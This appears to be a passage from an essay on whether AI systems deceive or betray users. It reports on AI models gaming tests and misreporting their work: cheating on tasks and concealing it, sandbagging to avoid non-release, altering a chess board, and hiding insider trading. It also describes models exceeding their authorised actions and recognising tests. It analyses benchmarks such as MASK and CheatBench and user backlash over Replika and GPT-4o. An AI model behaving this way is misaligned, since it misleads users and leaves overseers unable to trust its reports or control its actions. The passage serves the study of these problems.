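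*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls Ward and colleagues' definition functional because it relies on observable behaviour, even though it includes the word "intentionally". The two kinds of definition therefore overlap, but they can classify a particular falsehood differently. Suppose the talking assistant in the driver's navigation app tells her that the bypass is closed when it is open.

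| Why the assistant says it | Intentional deception? | Functional deception? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty traffic feed lists the bypass as closed | No | No, this is an error |
| Training rewarded visits to the shop, and drivers who heard the statement drove past it | Only if the assistant aims at the false belief, which the rewards alone don't establish | Yes |
| A new instruction to sell coffee leads it to plan the falsehood in its written reasoning | Yes, if that reasoning is a fair guide to what it is doing | Not clearly, because the statement has no history of success |

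By Ward and colleagues' definition, the first case isn't deception because the assistant acts as though the bypass is closed. To test the second case, an engineer could retrain the assistant in a town where every road passes the shop, with a small reward for accurate traffic reports. If it stopped announcing false closures there, that would suggest it had intended, in Ward and colleagues' sense, to change the driver's route. The engineer could also check whether the assistant still sends delivery vans over the bypass.

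### How MASK separates lies from errors

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asks a model about the same fact with and without pressure to say something false. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when nothing is pushing it towards a particular answer. This is simpler than retraining a commercial model to test one sentence, which would be expensive and which outsiders can't do.

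The test has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). One prompt puts the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. Separately, the researchers ask the question directly three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief. A second model identifies what each response claims, and a program compares the claims.

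If a model consistently answers that the poverty rate was above 5 per cent, then writes a press statement that puts it at 3 per cent, MASK records a lie. If the model had answered 3 per cent every time, MASK would record an honest statement and a false belief. Evasive statements and inconsistent beliefs go into a third category.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten for which they list exact rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. No model they show was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A user who judged a model's honesty by its accuracy would therefore often have been wrong.

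Newer models do much better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard tests models on 500 private examples that developers can't train on, and gives the share in which each model did not lie. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises results that Anthropic published for its own models.

| Model | Examples without a lie | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 95.3% | Scale Labs |
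| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 82.1% | Scale Labs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% | Scale Labs |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9% | Scale Labs |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5% | Scale Labs |

The highest score on the leaderboard is 96.3 per cent, slightly above the 96.1 per cent that led Scale AI's *MASK* page in September 2025. Anthropic reports a 92 per cent honesty rate for Claude Opus 4.7 (*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026).

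These scores overstate honesty because they count evasions, and responses where the model has no stable belief, as honest. Scale Labs puts such responses at about 25 to 35 per cent across models. If a model scored 95 per cent and 30 per cent of its responses were of this kind, it said what it believed in only 65 per cent of examples. A model can also score higher because it has fewer stable beliefs to contradict. MASK covers only false statements, so an assistant that never mentioned the bypass would not count as lying.

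MASK's definition of lying includes an intention to mislead, but it doesn't test for one. Ren and colleagues say they built that intention into the situations instead. In 27 per cent of the private examples, the instructions give the model the true facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. In these cases, whoever wrote the instructions seems to be the main deceiver, as the company does in the sponsored route example.

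A supporter of the performance-based account can accept all these results. With the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend, a user could trust a model's answers about poverty while distrusting press statements it writes for a politician. But she would have to consider who gains from a false statement, and she couldn't learn that from a record of the model's accuracy on neutral questions.

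### Reports from developers and evaluators

MASK mostly tests what a model says in a short exchange. Developers and evaluators also test agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with software tools and then report what they did. A user who didn't watch the work has to rely on that report.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings up to mid-2025. In one simulation, a model made a trade using inside information and then sometimes hid the reason from its manager. In others, models gave wrong answers on purpose after learning that good results would prevent their release, or tried to alter the board in a chess game they were losing. Hiding an ability is close to what Danaher calls hidden state deception, and a false report to a manager is external state deception.

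Later tests found similar behaviour in newer models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) covers a disclosure OpenAI made in September.

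The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

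Later in September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some of them it did not accurately disclose its actions, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The model also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI found lies, careless summaries, or both without seeing the tests.

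Models also differ widely. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 described low rates of undesirable behaviour, though developers have an interest in reporting this. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs CheatBench, a test of how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 for Muse Spark 1.3, 75 for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 for Grok. The security company Gray Swan found a similar order in 25 scenarios, with 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, 50.9 for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Dir.bg's *Изкуственият интелект се научи да мами*. Cheating can mislead users, as when a model presents copied work as original, but it doesn't always involve deception.

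### When cheating changes the score

A June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why it is difficult to measure what a model can do while setting honesty aside, as a supporter of the performance-based account might want to. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

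METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the problem as intended. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
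|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

To see how one set of runs can produce such different results, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves six without cheating, cheats to get the right result on eight, and fails the other six. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the testers exclude the eight cheating runs, the rate is six out of 12, or 50 per cent, and they have less data on the tasks that matter most.

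METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It also thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat. It concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR's definition concerns what the task was and doesn't mention deceit, so a model can violate it without being dishonest. But a user who receives a finished program can't easily tell whether the model solved the problem or found the answer somewhere, and only the first kind of success will help her with a problem that nobody has solved yet. She can rely on the performance score only if the model reports its methods honestly or somebody else catches it when it doesn't. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol also had a tendency to conceal misbehaviour.

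### Role-play, training and talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues compare much of this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which impressed many people. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs such as "give", "orange" and "eat" until he got what he wanted.

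They think researchers on AI deception have also relied too much on striking stories, weak controls and vague theories, and have been too quick to take the intentional stance. In one famous story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story usually leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to. That shows models can underperform when instructed to, but not that they are inclined to underperform without being told.

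Some of the later work is less open to this criticism. MASK compares answers with and without pressure, and CheatBench reports rates rather than anecdotes. The AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and his colleagues wrote their paper, compared several models in its tests of unauthorised attacks. But the paper's distinction between what a model can do (capability) and what it tends to do (propensity) still matters. GPT-6 Astra may have completed more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol because it tried more often or because it was better at finishing them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counting attempts as well as completed attacks.

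Role-play is another possible explanation. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor who betrays his friends on stage may be loyal at home. Many tests place a model in an invented company and give it a goal that is easiest to reach by lying, so the model may just be continuing the story. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure in the MASK test, Ren and colleagues took it out of its role and asked about its earlier statement. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. They take this as confirmation that the test finds lies, but a model that had only been playing a role could also admit afterwards that its statement was untrue.

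Role-play is a much weaker excuse for a false statement when somebody relies on it. An audience knows that it is watching a play, but a customer who takes a call from a fraudster posing as a bank manager doesn't know that he is acting. Likewise, a coding agent that tells a user it has tested her program when it hasn't gives her a false belief, even if it was playing a role.

Others might say that such behaviour is only an artefact of training. Suppose a developer's automatic grader rewards reports containing "all tests passed" but rarely checks whether anyone ran the tests. Training will favour the phrase, and the model may keep using it without aiming to mislead anyone. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a related difficulty, in which the model had become less likely to stop before completing a task but also more likely to continue without permission.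 Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the right balance is hard to find.

This is a good objection to claims about malice, but it supports the claim that the deception is functional. If the phrase survived because it misled the grader into accepting unfinished work, it is functionally deceptive, as the firefly's flash is. If it survived only because most of the rewarded reports were true, a false report is closer to an error. Researchers would have to look at what training rewarded to tell which happened, and outsiders can seldom do that.

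Training can also make the tests harder to interpret. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the problems and reward correct behaviour in further training. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8 per cent of Gray Swan's tests. That may well be a real improvement, but METR warned in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to evade detection. A low score is more reassuring if the testers know how the developer achieved it.

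### From deception to betrayal

If the driver's assistant has learned to announce false closures because they bring customers to the shop, it has deceived her in the functional sense, and she can say so without proving anything about its inner life. The firefly also deceives the males it eats, but nobody thinks it betrays them, because they never trusted it and it isn't responsible for what it does. The driver did trust her assistant, so her case is closer to betrayal. But the assistant still isn't responsible for what it does, and meeting Ward and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't make it responsible. The simple program that learned to bluff in the war game meets all three of their conditions, and it would be silly to blame it.

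The evidence therefore supports "it deceived me" much better than "it betrayed me", at least if betrayal means a wrong committed by someone responsible for it. The case for betrayal is weaker still on the stricter definition from Wacquez and colleagues, which requires self-interest and an intention to harm. A model that misreports unfinished work may have learned to get a good score, but that hardly shows it meant to hurt the user. On Nguyen's broader definition, a system can betray people by failing once they have stopped questioning it, so they wouldn't need any of these tests to accuse it of betrayal.

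The performance-based account is consistent with these findings only without the assumption that the machine has nothing to gain from a false report. The operators in the milk plant lost trust after failures because they could see the output fall. A user whose agent fails but reports success may trust it more afterward. To judge how much to trust it, she needs a way to check its reports independently and to know what its developer rewarded it for. If the developer knew that the agent misreported its work and sold it to her without a warning, she would have a much stronger case that the developer had betrayed her.

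## Reports of betrayal by systems in use, and who is blamed

A user who catches an AI agent misreporting its work can blame the agent, the developer that trained it, or the employer that told her to use it. Most experimenters ask only about the machine, but people who complain in public about a product they use every day can choose whom to accuse. Some of the best-documented complaints come from two groups who lost something they valued: users of Replika, an AI companion app, and users of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT.

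### Who gets counted

Suppose 40 drivers learn that a shop pays to influence the route their navigation app gives them. Thirty don't care, five quietly delete the app, and five post furious messages under a hashtag. A researcher who collects those messages hears only from the furious drivers, one of whom may have posted 20 times. A survey on the app's forum would miss the five who deleted it. In an interview, the researcher can ask whether a driver blames the app or the company, but interviews usually reach few people, and those who volunteer may have stronger feelings than those who don't.

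Posts avoid the risk that a questionnaire's list of moral words will influence the answers. A driver who calls the app a liar in a post chose that word herself, but she is also writing for an audience and may exaggerate.

Official investigators, unlike psychologists, can often demand internal documents. But they usually step in only when the harm looks serious or somebody may have broken the law. They also look for a party that can pay a fine or change its practices, so they would name a company even if every user blamed the software.

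### Replika after February 2023

Many Replika users treat their companion as a romantic partner, and paying subscribers could role-play erotically with it. On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without telling them, and companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject".

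De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023 and used a program to classify the tone of each. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and about 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. The share of negative posts didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the update very probably caused the reaction. But the researchers' categories included anger and sadness, not betrayal, and didn't distinguish whom a user was angry with. A complaint about the chatbot, such as "My Replika has gone cold", and one about the company, such as "Luka robbed me", could both count as negative.

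They also asked 120 users to imagine permanently losing their companion, their favourite app, their car, a pet and so on. On a 100-point scale, users expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of Replika (74.9) as by the loss of the app (75.4). But they expected to mourn Replika more than anything else on the list except the pet. These users may have been unusually loyal, since Replika's chief executive helped to post the survey on the company's channels. Their answers describe something beyond disappointment, but not betrayal, since people can mourn a loss without thinking that they were wronged.

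Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, looked more closely at what users said. They coded 111 Reddit posts, drawn at random from new posts of 2024 and the top posts of 2023, and their 4,401 comments. They present themes and quotations rather than counts, and they reworded the quotations to protect privacy, so we can't tell how often anyone used the word "betrayal".

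Users in these discussions distrusted both Luka and their companions, and weren't sure either had good intentions. Some called themselves Luka's "test bunnies", and one thought the company had exploited the companion as well as its users. Some saw their companion as the one who hurt them, including a user who was shaken when it declared its love and immediately started talking about divorce.

Whether a user feels betrayed by her AI companion after an update may depend on whether she thinks it is still the same companion. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people experience an update as a loss when they can no longer see the new version as the companion they knew. If she thinks a stranger has replaced her companion, she can hardly accuse the stranger of betrayal, because she never trusted it, so she can only accuse whoever replaced her companion.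 If she thinks it is the same companion behaving differently, she can feel that it has rejected her. The paper also describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms. Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress and grief immediately afterwards, so this kind of reaction was not limited to Replika's change.

According to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, the users who accused Luka said that advertisements promising erotic content had lured them into using the app, and they collected the advertisements as proof. In Hawley's terms, they were accusing the company of breaking a commitment. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company didn't see how to make the app both unfiltered and safe for everyone. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

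### ChatGPT without GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It restored GPT-4o within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Users had little reason to accuse GPT-4o of anything, because it disappeared rather than turning cold as Replika's companions had.

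*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyse posts from the protest on X.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts analysed | 1,482, all in English | 57,419, in many languages |
| Coding | Two people, plus word lists | GPT-4o mini, with some checks |
| Signs of loss or betrayal | 27% expressed attachment to the model; about 14% used words of grief, attachment or betrayal | 15% gave trust or their relationship with the model as a reason to keep it |
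| Signs of blame | 49% of replies went to the accounts of OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman | 22% called on the company to explain itself or take responsibility |

Neither researcher coded betrayal separately. A post that expressed only grief could match Lai's word list, so the 14 per cent isn't the share of posts that expressed betrayal. None of these percentages is a share of GPT-4o's users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest accounts wrote 28 per cent of the posts. Wu hasn't finished checking the reliability of the coding, so Wu's percentages are rough.

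What users wrote is better evidence of whom they blamed than the number of replies to Altman and OpenAI, since GPT-4o has no account they could have replied to instead. One user told Altman, "This feels cruel, Sam." Another asked people not to hate GPT-5, writing, "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." Lai concludes that users directed their accusations of betrayal and cruelty at the people and institutions that control the system.

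Users also had a practical reason to address the company, whoever was to blame. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some people tried to recreate their companion on a different service. Few #keep4o posts describe trying this. One user who called the model Rui wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". For a user who believed this, only OpenAI could bring the companion back.

Still, the accusations don't seem to be just a stronger form of grief. Of the 31 posts that described the change in terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52 per cent) also mentioned rights, choice or consent, compared with about 15 per cent of the posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Words of grief and attachment were no more common in those 31 posts than elsewhere. That sample is tiny, but Wu's much larger one also fits this reading. Among posts that made a demand, 46 per cent wanted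 the company to account for its conduct and 42 per cent wanted GPT-4o back. Only about 1 per cent asked for compensation or similar redress.

Only some of the users who complained felt grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user who compared the change to losing a companion, and another who objected that the new version reasoned badly and contradicted itself. The performance-based account adequately explains the second complaint.

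Some users did accuse the software itself. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a Reddit user claims that GPT-5 made things up and then "pretended to have read my story". Another, writing about GPT-5.1, complains that the system ignores the user's choice of model and uses "whatever it feels like". The cause may have been company policy rather than the software itself. According to Wu, OpenAI had confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, regardless of which one the user had picked.

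Perhaps people blame the system when something goes wrong within a conversation, and the company when it changes or withdraws the product. The quotations fit that pattern, but neither Lai nor Wu tested it.

### Good work without permission

Removing a model is clearly the company's decision, but when an agent acts for a user, it's harder to say who decided what. In the July 2026 study *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5.

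| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where the work is acceptable but the user wishes the agent hadn't acted without her approval. They connect it to Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability and integrity, since an agent can write well and still act without its user's authorisation.

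The email is not a clear example of overstepping, though, because the task was to draft and send it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The email also had the lowest success rating, which may explain some of the loss of trust. On the performance-based account, people would want a check before any action they can't undo, whatever they think of the agent's motives.

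The schedule is a better example, even though less was at stake. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder. The schedule was useful, but one student complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file. A rating of the schedule's quality would not have included that complaint.

Betrayal seems too strong a word for any of this. When the researchers asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews, which meant they wanted the developers to change the product.

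### Cars that recognised the test

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the designers deliberately built the deception into the product. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The software kept the pollution controls fully on during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

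The software had no intent of its own, but its designers did, which fits Lee and See's remark that automation embodies the intentions of its designers. An owner who bought the car because Volkswagen advertised it as clean could fairly say that the company betrayed her, whether or not she thought of her car as dishonest.

The car started every morning and drove well, so the owner couldn't tell from driving it that anything was wrong. A supporter of the performance-based account can rightly answer that emissions are part of a car's performance, and that researchers helped to expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road. But the cause still matters to an owner who has to decide what else to doubt. If a faulty sensor had caused the pollution, she would distrust the sensor, but knowing that the company cheated gives her reason to distrust its other figures too.

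The Volkswagen case supports the view that the betrayal is real and that the people behind the machine commit it. On this view, machines can't betray anyone, as Ryan holds, but people whom a company has cheated through a machine can still be right to feel betrayed. This also fits what many people already think. In an earlier experiment, participants read about a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest, and most of them said the property's owner or manager was also a deceiver.

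### Double agents

In *AI and Trust*, Schneier applies this position to AI. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on someone's intentions and character, from social trust, which rests on laws and systems that make strangers behave predictably. Someone who asks a friend to deliver a package relies on interpersonal trust, while someone who pays the post office to do it relies on social trust.

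People sometimes mistake companies for friends, and Schneier expects them to do so even more with AI. Chatbots talk like people, and an assistant that manages someone's life has to know a lot about them. But these are still services that companies run for profit. If an assistant recommends a hotel, the traveller can't tell whether the hotel suits her or has paid the company a kickback. Schneier calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while secretly working for their owners.

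The double agent metaphor is slightly misleading. A human double agent chooses to deceive one side, whereas Schneier holds that AIs have no agency. A bugged telephone would fit his view better, because people who discover the bug may take their anger out on the phone but know that somebody else was listening.

He concludes that governments should regulate the companies that build and control AI rather than the AI itself. He wants those who hold people's data to have a legal duty to act in those people's interests, similar to the duty doctors and lawyers have to their clients. He also wants laws that make companies disclose how they train their systems, and he wants the public to have publicly built models that don't depend on a company.

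Schneier thinks companies benefit when people mistake a service for a friend, because those users forget how much power the company has. Talk of "trustworthy AI" can also distract people from the company's role, as Ryan feared. If a navigation app is certified as trustworthy, a driver it sends to a sponsor's shop may ask what is wrong with the app, when she should ask who was paid to send her there. Schneier also uses the phrase "trustworthy AI", but he adds that it requires trustworthy people in control.

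The protests over GPT-4o are some evidence against Schneier's prediction that people will forget the company. Many of the protesters were very attached to the model, yet they knew that OpenAI had taken it away. But OpenAI had announced the change, whereas a company that takes kickbacks has good reason to hide them, and users can't blame anyone for payments they never learn about. So his worry is more plausible for hidden influence than for public decisions.

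### Behaviour that nobody intended

Volkswagen's engineers designed their cars to detect when they were being tested. A language model might learn to do this without being designed to, and its developer may find out only later. It is harder to argue that the people behind a system committed the betrayal when none of them wanted or expected what it did.

Suppose the assistant in the driver's navigation app starts announcing false road closures, which its developer never intended. Whether the developer has betrayed her depends largely on what it knew and what it had promised.

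If engineers saw the false closures in tests and the company released the assistant without a warning, the case is close to Volkswagen's, because the company knowingly let her rely on false information, even though it didn't design the assistant to give it.

If the company advertised accurate traffic reports and never checked them, it was careless. Carelessness can be a betrayal when someone has accepted responsibility for something important. A babysitter who goes out for a drink and leaves a child alone has betrayed the parents, even if she wished the child no harm. Wacquez and colleagues would disagree, because they hold that betrayal requires an intention to harm. But if betrayal is any breach of trust that wrongs the person who trusted, the driver can reasonably say that the company betrayed her.

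The hardest case is one in which the company tested the assistant carefully and couldn't have foreseen its behaviour. The driver has a false belief and arrives late, but it's hard to find anyone who has betrayed her. This doesn't show that the assistant did, though some people may conclude that it must have. Similarly, if a new medicine has an undetectable side effect, neither the manufacturer nor the pill has betrayed the patients, though the manufacturer may owe them compensation.

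A company is easier to accuse of betrayal once it knows that its system is misleading users. Wu recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made its answers too flattering. If OpenAI had kept the update, knowing that users took the praise for an honest opinion, those users would have had a much better case that the company was betraying them.

Schneier writes that there is always a human responsible for what an AI does, at least for the near future. This is easier to accept if "responsible" means having to answer for the behaviour and put it right than if it means being guilty of it, because sometimes nobody is guilty. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI had to answer to an Australian inquiry for its agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An inquiry like this can hold a company to account without finding that it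 betrayed anyone. To establish betrayal, investigators would also need to know what the company had learned beforehand about its agents' behaviour and what it had led people to expect.
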